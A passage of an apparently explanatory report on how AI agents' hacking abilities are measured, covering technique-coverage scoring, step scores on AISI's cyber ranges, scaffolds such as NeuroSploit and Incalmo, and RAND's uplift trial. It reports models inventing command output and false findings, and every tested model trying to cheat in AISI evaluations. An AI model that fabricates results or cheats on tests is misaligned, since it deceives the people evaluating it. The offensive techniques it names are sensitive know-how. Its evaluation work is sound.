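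In the 2024 test, the model had to move from one computer to another specified computer without guidance. The researchers ran the test 15 times per model and counted the actions. The later tests included a worm scenario in which the model had to use Lateral Tool Transfer. Cyber Security News reports that Llama 3.1 70B reached the goal in 8 steps and left 32 traces, while Cohere's Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. All the models reportedly set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators.

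GBHackers' *MITRE Releases OCCULT Framework to Address AI Security Challenges* (2025) reports that an agent acting at random needed 130 steps. If random actions eventually succeed, credit for Lateral Tool Transfer is almost no evidence of skill. The step count distinguishes the agents much better, and on a monitored network the traces an agent leaves might matter even more.

These results measure something closer to carrying out an attack than any multiple-choice score does. But the test covers a short stretch of an attack, and the model can face only the obstacles built into the simulator.

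### Knowing an attack and carrying it out

SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes the OCCULT researchers as saying that "simply testing knowledge recall or memory is insufficient", because an attacker also has to perceive the environment and use tools.

Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work*, a 2026 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, supports them with evidence from newer models. Koyalwar ran Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four open models, including Kimi K3, against 54 deliberately vulnerable web applications, giving the agents no source code or hints. He then read the logs of all the failures, which also happened to number 54. In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right weakness but could not complete the exploit, and in only one did it fail to find the weakness.

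Three agents could probably have passed a multiple-choice question about the attack they were attempting, but each made mistakes carrying it out. One named the known flaw and the right technique three times in forty turns and did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack but failed because it encoded one character wrongly, an error similar to the syntax errors on Google DeepMind's challenges. The third read the correct machine name in a file, then sent its requests to a different machine 24 times in a row.

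In terms of the probability of completing a chain, a step's success rate is roughly the chance that the agent knows what to do, *k*, times the chance that it carries this out, *e*:

$$p_i = k_i \times e_i$$

A question test estimates only *k*. Suppose an agent has *k* = 0.918 at each of six steps, which is DeepSeek-R1's score on the longer test, and *e* = 0.5. It would complete 0.9% of its attacks. Perfect knowledge would raise this to only 1.6%, but raising *e* to 0.8 would raise it to 15.7%. The formula is crude, since an agent can look up what it doesn't know or find a method by trial and error, so a low score on a question test doesn't prove that an agent is harmless.

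Koyalwar can't yet tell whether a failed agent lacked the skill or was unlucky in that run, and his two ways of measuring this give results that differ by a factor of about five. Kimi K3, the best open model, solved 45 of the 54 targets, so it usually turned its knowledge into a working attack. The targets were single web applications and had no ATT&CK labels. Koyalwar also mentions CyberGym, a benchmark of software flaws on which solve rates fell to 3.5% when the model got the code without a description of the flaw. Finding the flaw seems to have been a large part of the difficulty in that test.

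Other evidence suggests that the gap persists even as both abilities improve. The security company Forescout found in 2026 that all the models it tested could complete its vulnerability research tasks and half could produce working exploits. A year earlier, 45% had passed basic vulnerability research and 7% exploit development. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND study in which people struggled with hacking tasks despite AI help, and the benefit of that help was not statistically significant. RAND's newer research found that agents available in April 2026 put hacking capabilities within reach of far more people, including those without expertise. Novices seem to benefit much less from advice than from an agent that carries out the tasks.

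The same gap appears in defence. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, had models search 75,000 to 135,000 log records, without guiding questions, for traces of real attack procedures covering 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that none of 11 leading models passed, although such models explain the techniques fluently. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the malicious events under every tactic.

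### What the label adds

A technique label connects a question to other data about the same technique. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* compares a test of models as attack assistants with five years of data on how often real attackers use each technique. Evaluators can use such a comparison to see whether a model is weak on common techniques or only on rare ones. Defenders can check whether they can detect the techniques on which a model gives good advice. Labels also reveal gaps in a test, such as the four tactics that CyberSecEval left out.

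Question tests mapped to attack techniques don't show whether an agent can carry out techniques in sequence, because the percentage of correct answers doesn't depend on the order of the questions, even when they come from one connected scenario.

A question's technique label also doesn't establish which technique an agent would use on the same problem. In Koyalwar's tests, half of all successful runs departed from the intended path, and 27% used a different exploit from the one the challenge's designer intended. Crediting those runs with the designer's technique would have marked the wrong technique as covered.

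## AI agents scored by techniques completed on test networks

On a test network, an agent has to carry out a technique rather than recognise it in a question, and the evaluator can read the logs to see which technique it used. Some evaluators score agents by the number of techniques that worked, and they face the same choices as testers of security products.

Dos Santos (2026) tested nine language models this way in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*. Dos Santos, an independent researcher, also wrote NeuroSploit, the scaffold the models ran in. The scores were close to perfect, so the study is useful for examining what makes up a high technique count.

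### Fourteen techniques on a practice network

The test network was the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free practice lab that the security company Orange Cyberdefense maintains. It has five Windows machines in three domains, all with planted weaknesses. The domains form two separately administered groups, called forests, and an attacker can cross from one to the other.

Dos Santos defined 14 technique categories for this network, including Kerberoasting, password spraying, abuse of the service that issues login certificates, and crossing between the forests. The list divides attacks differently from ATT&CK. For example, it separates Kerberoasting from AS-REP Roasting, a related attack on login tickets, while ATT&CK groups both under one technique, Steal or Forge Kerberos Tickets.

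Every run began with an ordinary employee's login, so the test did not cover how an agent would break into the network. All nine models ran with the scaffold, and three Claude models also ran without it. Without the scaffold, the models received the same login, a description of the network, the same hacking tools, and an instruction to test every domain thoroughly. Dos Santos ran each combination three times, for up to eight hours and without human help, and reported the medians.

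| Claude model | Coverage with scaffold | Chain stages with scaffold | Coverage without | Chain stages without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 53.6% | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.2% | 39.3% | 14.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 96.4% | 91.7% | 21.4% | 8.6% |

The chain columns show step scores on seven predefined attack chains. The bare models' step scores were less than half their technique coverage. Opus 4.8 could perform about half the techniques but never started four of the seven chains.

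The bare models never tried to abuse the certificate service, cross between the forests or look for persistence, and they earned no credit for abusing Group Policy, the settings that a domain sends to its machines. Dos Santos thinks the models fall back on familiar attacks, because Kerberoasting appears in far more training documents than certificate abuse. That is plausible for the attacks, but looking for persistence means checking whether an earlier intruder has left a way back in, which is a defender's job. The bare models were told to enumerate, attack and escalate privileges, and the study's list of 22 representative planted weaknesses includes nothing related to persistence. It is therefore hard to fault the models for skipping that check, although missing one category lowers coverage by 7.1 points.

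### What counted as proof

An agent inside the scaffold earned credit for a technique only if it produced raw output from a tool. An agent that claimed to have cracked a password had to log in with it. A second model then reviewed each finding.

Without this strictness, an evaluator would have credited many techniques that failed, because between 28% and 47% of the bare models' findings were false. The models invented the output of commands they had never run, read error messages as successes, or assumed that a password worked without trying it.

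Dos Santos deliberately limited how far the agent went to prove the most dangerous techniques. DCSync, which abuses the way domain controllers share password data, could expose every account in a domain, but the agent copied the data for only one unimportant account. Dos Santos concedes that for some techniques, coverage therefore shows that they were within the agent's reach, not that it completed them. For DCSync the difference is probably small, since the agent already had the rights it needed to copy the rest.

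Dos Santos defines coverage as the share of the 14 categories that the agent confirmed, but a score of 96.4% is 13.5 out of 14, so an incomplete attempt seems to earn half a point. Under that rule, bare Opus 4.8, with seven categories confirmed and three incomplete, would score 60.7% rather than the reported 53.6%. The rule does reproduce the reported 39.3% for bare Opus 4.7, which would score only 21.4% if incomplete attempts earned nothing. Medians over several runs may explain some of the mismatch. Dos Santos also reports three runs for each bare model in the protocol but nine in the analysis of failures. The models rank in the same order under either rule, but the exact percentages deserve little trust until someone else repeats the test. Both the lab and the scaffold are free to download.

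An agent can also get a tick for a technique it carried out badly. One of the 14 categories is password spraying that stays within the limit on failed logins, after which a company's system locks the account. Opus 4.8 without the scaffold has a tick for this category, but dos Santos reports that it exceeded the limit four times and would have locked employees out of a real network.

### How much of the answer the scaffold contains

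NeuroSploit has 22 agents for attacking Active Directory, each a written playbook that lists the tools to use, the decisions to make and the signs of success. Each of the 14 categories has at least one matching playbook. Seven further playbooks link techniques into chains, and the chain score is based on the same seven chains. Dos Santos therefore scored the bare models on routes that he had written into the scaffold and that the models had no way of knowing.

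The test shows how well a model follows good instructions for techniques already known to be present on the network. Supplying those instructions is legitimate, since scaffolds exist to provide expertise, the techniques are publicly documented, and a real attacker could use the same software. The scaffold also surveyed the network first and left out two playbooks for which it found no opening. Unlike Caldera, the model still had to read the results and adapt its commands. A network with a weakness that no playbook covers would test a different ability. Dos Santos lists the use of only one network as a limitation and names other practice labs for future work.

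Dos Santos concludes that the scaffold matters more than the model. Without it, the best of the three Claude models covered 2.5 times as many techniques as the worst, and with it the nine models were within 4% of each other. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, because seven of the nine models reached the maximum score. Dos Santos also compared the complete scaffold only with no scaffold, and didn't report a run in which a model received just the names of the 14 categories. That test would be easy to run, and the list alone might close much of the gap, because the most common failure without the scaffold was leaving an available technique untried.

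Other evidence on specialised scaffolds is much less favourable. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source scaffolds for penetration testing, each running DeepSeek V3.2, on the same set of web hacking challenges. The baselines were two general coding agents with simple prompts, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, which scored 72 and 69, more than most of the specialised scaffolds. Three of the six scaffolds with a knowledge base did markedly better without it, and one of them rose from 42 to 57. Another scaffold did about as well with a reduced set of tools as with a large one.

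The two studies are compatible if written expertise helps mainly when it fits the target. Peng and colleagues found in the logs that the knowledge bases often misled the agents by supplying material about the wrong kind of weakness. Knowledge bases helped consistently only when they held tested attack code for the specific flaw the agent faced. NeuroSploit's playbooks matched GOAD category by category. Playbooks written for one list of techniques may therefore add nothing on a network where the list is different.

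### Whether the models had seen the network before

GOAD has been public since 2023, so descriptions of it may be in the models' training data. Peng and colleagues report that other researchers who use the lab check for this by searching the command logs for steps that nothing earlier in the run could have prompted. For example, an agent that tries an account name before finding it may be remembering a walkthrough. Dos Santos doesn't report such a check.

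Memory can't easily explain the gap between the two conditions, because the same Claude models ran in both. The bare models also didn't behave as though they were reciting a solution, since Opus 4.8 did not try the certificate service. Memory may still have contributed to the perfect scores, because a scaffold that prompts for each technique in turn could help a model that half remembers the lab. Testing on a network whose weaknesses nobody has published would show how much memory helped.

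### What a perfect score can still distinguish

Seven of the nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Opus 4.7, covered all 14 categories, so ranking them requires one of the study's other measures, such as time or cost. Astra took over all three domains in 118 minutes and Opus 4.7 in 152. A run cost from $71.50 with Qwen 3.8 to $124.80 with Astra.

Astra wrote a correct command on the first attempt 97% of the time, Opus 4.8 91% and Opus 4.7 78%, which may be the most informative difference between the models. GOAD has no detection products, so a wrong command there does little more than waste time. On a monitored network it could raise an alarm. If an attack took six commands with no second tries, these rates would give Astra an 83% chance of succeeding and Opus 4.7 a 23% chance. NeuroSploit does nothing to avoid detection products, and Dos Santos expects coverage to be lower almost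 anywhere that has defenders.

Counting individual weaknesses instead of categories also separates the models. By dos Santos's count, GOAD has 31 weaknesses of these kinds. Opus 4.8 found all of them, Opus 4.7 found 29 and Opus 4.6 found 27. Opus 4.6 has a full tick for abusing the certificate service although it missed one of the two certificate weaknesses, much as a security product can earn a tick with a single detection rule. The two counts disagree in one place, where the table of categories gives Opus 4.7 a tick for Group Policy abuse but the count of weaknesses lists it as having missed that weakness.

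The chain score reflects some failures that the ticks do not. Opus 4.6 earned ticks for forcing a machine to log in to the attacker, for certificate abuse and for moving between database servers. It still missed one stage in the chain that joins the first two techniques and another in the database chain, because it got a command wrong and corrected it too late to meet the stage's time limit.

### Success rates by stage

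An evaluator can report how often an agent succeeds under each technique label, instead of whether it ever did. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, did this on 14 practice machines. They divided each machine into 8 to 22 subtasks and sorted the subtasks into seven categories. They tested three single models and three agents built from several cooperating modules, all powered by GPT-4. The models are long out of date, but the scoring method is still instructive.

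| Category | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | PenHeal (modular agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Credential attacks | 57% | 29% | 60% |
| Exploiting known vulnerabilities | 70% | 23% | 80% |
| Post-exploitation | 82% | 36% | 73% |
| Man-in-the-middle | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web exploitation | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Active Directory | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Categories with any success | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

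If one success were enough to count a technique as completed, all six systems in the study would tie at 86%, although GPT-4 completed about three times as many subtasks as Gemini in exploiting known vulnerabilities. The completion rates also show where an attack would probably stop. If the stages were independent, an attack that required GPT-4 to do reconnaissance, steal credentials, exploit a flaw and extend its access would succeed about a third of the time. Huang and colleagues report no success rate for whole machines against which to check this estimate.

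The seven categories are only loosely tied to ATT&CK. The paper describes them as ATT&CK tactics, but ATT&CK lists man-in-the-middle attacks as a technique, and Active Directory is a kind of target. One label gives PowerShell the ID of Unix Shell, a different sub-technique. The categories also differ greatly in size. The Active Directory category contains a single technique, recovering a password from a settings file, and five of the six systems scored 100% on it. A year later, bare Opus 4.8 scored 54% on dos Santos's 14 Active Directory categories. GPT-4 was not the better attacker, though someone comparing only the two percentages might think it was.

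The averaging method also affects the scores. GPT-4's overall score of 72.7% is the plain mean of its seven rates, so one Active Directory technique counts as much as all the reconnaissance techniques together. By the same method PenHeal, a modular scaffold, would score 73.3%, slightly better than the single GPT-4 model, but Huang and colleagues report an overall score of 52.1% for it, which is much worse.

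Huang and colleagues also added five features to each modular agent, one at a time, and measured the effect on the overall rate. A planner that revises its plan after failures raised the three agents' rates by 11 to 27 points. A monitor that reacts to live network traffic raised them by only 5 points, but it made man-in-the-middle attacks possible. If agents were scored by the number of categories they cover, the monitor would therefore raise an agent's score from six out of seven to seven out of seven. The planner would presumably not change that score, although it raised the overall rate at least twice as much as the monitor did.

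### Remembering what the agent has covered

Another feature, a shared memory of earlier results, raised the completion rate by 4 to 14 points. The biggest gain was for PentestGPT, a 2023 scaffold that keeps a tree of the tasks it has tried and those it still has to do. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) gave two later versions of PentestGPT a more specific kind of memory, which they call coverage memory. "Coverage" here means the parts of the target, such as a network service or a web page, that the agent has already examined, and is unrelated to ATT&CK.

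In the newer version, one copy of the model, the planner, chooses the next task and another carries it out. The planner sees only a few recent tasks and results, so in a long attack it could repeat exploration it no longer had a record of. To prevent this, the researchers had the software copy each new result into notes that the planner could consult before proposing more exploration.

They tested it on three public practice machines with Claude Opus 4.8. The agent took over every machine in every run they counted, with the notes and without them. On the two machines that they scored in detail, it completed all 14 subtasks each time. The notes therefore could not have raised either the number of completed attacks or the partial progress. (The researchers left out runs that a crash, a refusal by the model's provider or a spending limit had cut short, so the perfect record applies only to the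 remaining runs.)

| Practice machine | Planner decisions without notes | With notes | Cost without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 9.3 | 9.0 | $5.99 | $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | 9.0 | 6.3 | $3.60 | $3.04 |

Lovelace and colleagues don't credit the notes with the saving on Tr0ll. The agent had never repeated its exploration on that machine, even without the notes, so the notes had no repetition to prevent. There were also only three runs of each kind, and on Bob the cost of a single run without notes ranged from $1.84 to $10.28.

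The older version of PentestGPT, which used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and a human to type in its commands, had more room to improve. It stalled after 7 of the 14 subtasks on Bob, and after 9 and 7 in its two runs on Tr0ll. The researchers moved on to the newer version before trying the notes on Bob or Tr0ll. They tested the notes only on Metasploitable 2, an easy machine that the older version always solved, where the notes nearly tripled the model's thinking time and changed nothing else. In the three stalled runs, the agent usually had the information it needed but failed to act on it. On Tr0ll it once went back over earlier work as though it had forgotten it, but it got past this and stalled for another reason.

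To see a longer attack, Lovelace and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 three times on Enigma, a machine from the training site Hack The Box, with the notes switched off. Each run ended at the limit of 60 decisions with no access to the machine. The agent worked through 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all of them exploring or testing, and in two of the runs the final record contains no attempt to exploit anything. It never gave itself the same task twice, but it returned to the machine's two exposed services 20 to 25 times, each time with a slightly different question. An evaluator who scored how much of the target the agent had examined might have rated these runs highly. The sample is small and has no comparison, and the researchers haven't yet tried Enigma with the notes on, but the agent's problem looks more like a failure to commit to an attack than a failure of memory.

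Tests of separate stages tend to miss this kind of failure. Peng and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding an agent's weak points but unsuitable for judging whether it could plan a whole attack. In their experiments, about 57% of attempts on a published software flaw identified the right flaw but failed to build a working attack on it. When a challenge required combining several weaknesses, only one attempt in six completed the chain.

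## AI agents scored by progress along an attack path

An evaluator can test whether an agent can plan a whole attack by giving it a long one and counting the steps it completes. The agent starts inside a prepared network and works towards a fixed objective, such as a protected database. The evaluator can report this step score and the share of runs that reached the objective. Repeating a technique or trying an unnecessary one raises neither figure.

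### Thirty-two steps through a corporate network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, first ran seven models on two cyber ranges it had built. The better-known one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network, so AISI does not test how it would get in.

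The attack has 32 steps, and most of them need the result of an earlier one. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes an agent that starts with reconnaissance and a weak web application, then steals credentials and moves between machines. Later it has to reverse-engineer software, exploit a command-and-control system and tamper with the pipeline that builds the company's programs before it copies out the data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

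The table gives results for four models. Those for Anthropic's Claude models come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. Those for the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 come from CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Runs completed |
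|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 |

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but few of its runs can have ended near that number. Three reached step 32, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps. Kimi K3 leads Opus 4.6 only because of its one successful run, without which it would average about 15 steps.

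Ten runs are also too few for fine comparisons. A model with a 10% chance of finishing would fail all ten runs about a third of the time, so Opus 4.6 may be as capable of finishing as Kimi K3. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and each finished about 45% of its runs, their results would still differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished AISI's second range in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement.

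By the joint assessment in July, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished 6 and 7 of ten runs each.

### How reliable an agent must be to finish

If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finishes 30% of its runs would succeed at 96.3% of the steps it attempts, and a model that finishes 60% would succeed at 98.4%. The second model would fail less than half as often at each step, but a test that counts a technique as covered after one success in five tries would almost certainly give both models full coverage. A step score can therefore separate agents that all have full coverage.

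The same calculation gives an average of 18 steps for a model that finishes 30% of its runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so its failures came later in the chain than they would if every step were equally hard. This fits TechInformed's report that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, though ten runs are weak evidence of a pattern.

The step score depends on the token budget, much as coverage depends on the number of permitted tries. AISI found that models kept making progress as it allowed them more tokens, and it expects further progress beyond 100 million, so comparing two models at different budgets would be unfair. Some of the older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, and others stopped at 10 million. Comparing two models at 100 million tokens can therefore mean comparing ten runs with five.

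The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts depending on the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if the model failed by chance, but if it lacked a skill that some step requires, none of them would get past that step.

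### The same runs counted by technique

In these posts, AISI reports steps and completed runs but does not label the steps with ATT&CK techniques. To count techniques for the same runs, someone would have to label the actions from the logs, and labelers would disagree about some of them.

The lateral movement, credential theft and exfiltration stages would be easy to label because each corresponds to a whole tactic in the matrix. Reverse engineering is harder to place because an attacker can do it on his own computer without touching the victim's network, though the attack may be unable to continue without it.

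A technique count would probably overstate the progress of runs that stopped early. An intruder who crosses four subnets has to steal credentials and change machines repeatedly, and each repetition is a new step but often not a new technique. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 32 steps use 16 different techniques, 12 of which appear in the first half. An agent that stops after step 16 would score 50% on steps and 75% on technique coverage.

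Technique coverage could rise after an agent had stopped making progress. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 on average. An agent stuck there with plenty of tokens left may guess passwords, scan other machines and look for new flaws. A grader who counts techniques might credit each of these, although the agent's step score would stay at 11.

### Steps of unequal size

AISI's step score gives each of the 32 steps the same weight, although the steps differ in size. If the last ten steps took half of the expert's 20 hours, an agent that stopped at step 22 would have done work that takes the expert ten hours, but multiplying 20 hours by the fraction of steps completed would give almost 14.

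Partial progress can also be worth little to an attacker. CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and divides the work on each into stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% but reached the last stage on none of the flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 could still finish The Last Ones, presumably because the weaknesses planted there are easier to exploit than Chrome's.

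Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a way to rate unequal steps. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, rates each step of a scenario for vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security and social engineering. The ratings usually run from 0 to 10 and refer to difficulty for humans. If *cᵢ* is the rating for capability *i* and *n* is the number of capabilities, here five, the difficulty of the step is

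$$\text{step difficulty} = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

The hardest capability mostly determines a step's combined rating, so a step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security gets 3.2. Irregular then combines the steps of a scenario in the same way and adds a fifth of a separate rating for planning and orchestration, a skill that has no ATT&CK tactic.

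Irregular's worked example is MITRE's ten-step emulation plan for APT29, a Russian espionage group. The whole scenario scores 5.4, which is medium difficulty. The hardest steps are stealing data from the first machine (3.0) and moving to a second one (3.4), while collecting data on the second machine rates only 0.8. Based on these rounded figures, the two hardest steps contribute about half of the sum inside the logarithm, compared with 20% of a score that counts every step equally.

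Irregular designed SOLVE+ to rate scenarios before any AI system attempts them, but evaluators could also use the ratings as weights for partial progress. The weights would still be human judgements of what humans find hard, and AISI has found that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and that they easily complete others that people find hard.

### When one step blocks the rest

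AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", covers operational technology, the systems that control industrial machinery. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the industrial part, so AISI pointed out that the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

A serious fault of step scores is that they don't distinguish an agent that fails at step 11 and would fail at every later step from one that fails at step 11 but could do all the others. The second agent could finish the attack on another network where step 11 is easy. Testing techniques separately can reveal this difference, which gives coverage figures an advantage here.

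Even the step where an agent stops is hard to interpret. AISI says that a stall doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2 followed Opus 4.6's progress as far as step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 reached step 16 on average. On AISI's separate cyber tasks, which test one skill at a time, the two models performed about equally well at all four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2 therefore more likely failed at planning than lacked hacking skill in general, but it could also have stalled because the step needed one unusual skill. AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

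Evaluators could give a stalled agent the result of the blocked step and let it continue, as defense testers do with a white card. They would then report separately how far the agent got alone and with help.

Scoring agents along a fixed path has its own problems. CAISI notes that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path, whereas nobody plans such a path through a real company. Agents also leave the intended route, as they did in half of Koyalwar's successful runs. If an agent found its own way from step 9 to step 20, crediting it with the skipped steps would overstate what it had done, while withholding the credit would understate how close it was to the objective. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions, so AISI staff review the records of runs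 by hand before publishing scores. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test of two ranges in which misconfigured prompts led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that they could not solve the task within its rules.

### Any route to the data

Evaluators can avoid requiring a fixed attack path by scoring only the result. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines each, some based on reported attacks such as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. In that breach, the intruders entered through a known flaw in two web servers, found passwords stored in plain text and used them to copy data from 48 databases.

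A system succeeds on one of these networks if it obtains at least one critical asset, such as the data in a database, by any route. Singer and colleagues also measure the share of critical assets it obtains and the chance that a single run succeeds.

Singer and colleagues first tested existing hacking systems on ten of the networks, using the leading models of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only one system obtained anything, a simple setup in which the model typed its own commands after reading instructions that a domain expert had helped to write. To see where this setup failed, they divided a reference solution for each network into tasks. It completed between 1% and 30% of them, depending on the model. Across the existing systems, models pursued irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong, relied on fragile methods to control the machines they had taken over, and filled their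 context windows with old output.

MITRE's Caldera did no better. Its library holds more than 1,000 actions, but it did not reach the critical assets of an unfamiliar network. Singer and colleagues tried several of its strategies for choosing actions, and most made no progress.

In Incalmo, a language model chooses a high-level task, such as scanning a subnet or infecting a particular machine, and specialised software agents carry it out. Supporting services record what the system has learned about the network, work out possible attack routes and maintain access to compromised machines. The model receives a short summary of the situation instead of raw output.

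With Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, while the best other system, also with Sonnet 4, succeeded on three. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Much smaller models could also complete attacks on most of the networks. As with NeuroSploit, the scaffold contained expertise that the model would otherwise have needed. But Incalmo's tasks are general enough to apply to many networks, and results on 40 networks are better evidence of flexibility than results on one practice lab.

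The gap of 37 to 3 is probably smaller today, because the models AISI tested later are far better than those used in the baselines. Incalmo also used only publicly known flaws. The pass mark is generous, since a network counts as a success if the attacker obtains data from just one of many databases. An attacker who wants a particular database would care more about the share of assets obtained. Defense testers similarly record how much an attack affected the mission and for how long, not only whether it worked.

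When evaluators score only the final result, an agent that came within one step of the database scores the same as one that never left its first machine, so they need step data to see improvement before the first success.

### Scenarios with branches and employees

Irregular's working draft *CyScenarioBench* describes a test meant to keep some of the freedom of a real attack while still recording what happens along the way. Irregular's staff analyse a real incident and turn the attacker's decisions into an attack tree, which shows what must be true before each action. They then build a new network in which the model has to make similar decisions.

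Irregular distinguishes single tasks, paths that follow one branch of a tree, and campaigns with several possible routes. Campaigns can include obstacles that the other tests in this section lack, such as defensive monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who respond to deception with different levels of caution. In some scenarios the model has to pick out login details from a recorded meeting. The evaluators also record how a run fails, for example when the model chooses a dead-end branch or misidentifies the machines it controls and acts on that mistake. Irregular admits that its measurement of accumulating errors is still coarse and that no simulation fully reproduces a real company's defences and staff.

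The scores come from a later post, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares two OpenAI models on scenarios and on separate tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |

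GPT-5.6 Sol did well on most of the separate tasks but failed nearly three-quarters of its scenario attempts. Compounding failures could explain this, since an agent with an 85% chance of success at each of eight independent steps has a 27% chance of completing them all. They don't explain Astra's results as easily, because Astra never failed a separate task in network attack or exploitation but still failed 41% of its scenario attempts. The scenarios may contain harder steps than the separate tasks, or they may require evasion, at which Astra succeeds only half the time. Astra may also have trouble connecting steps that it can perform individually.

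Better evasion can't explain the newer model's improvement, though. Average success on scenarios more than doubled while the evasion score barely changed, so the older model must often have failed for other reasons.

Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. Irregular publishes both figures. Reporting only the 90% would repeat the fault of a coverage score that counts a technique as covered after a single success. Irregular did this evaluation together with OpenAI and keeps the scenarios private, which prevents models from memorising them but also prevents outsiders from judging how realistic they are.

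Irregular's third set of tests, FrontierCyber, gives the model a real, current product and an objective. The product has no planted weaknesses, so the model may have to discover a new flaw. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. An agent that finishes most scenarios on a prepared network may therefore fail against a well-defended product.

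### People and agents on the same attack chains

An agent's step score would be easier to interpret if evaluators knew how far people get on the same attack. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps people with limited skills attack computer systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and included three end-to-end attack chains.

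Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain, where it seemed to give them some basic skills or the motivation to carry on. On a step score, novices with AI might have looked clearly better than those without, although few in either group could have completed a difficult attack. Refusals also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

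Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which the model carries out commands itself, with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had had up to eight hours for the harder ones. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only slightly, when a process hung. Model use for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total.

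Both the models and the way people used them changed between the studies, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a chain that most people fail to complete can be too easy for an agent a few months later. Once an agent finishes every chain, neither the step score nor the completion rate can measure further improvement.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on the target. An intruder could use an earlier intruder's work in the same way, but in a test, an agent can then get credit for steps it did not perform. Evaluators can prevent this by restoring the network to its original state before each run.

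### What changes when somebody is defending

Neither AISI's two ranges nor RAND's challenges had active defenders. AISI says its ranges lack the defensive tools that real networks often have and have no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

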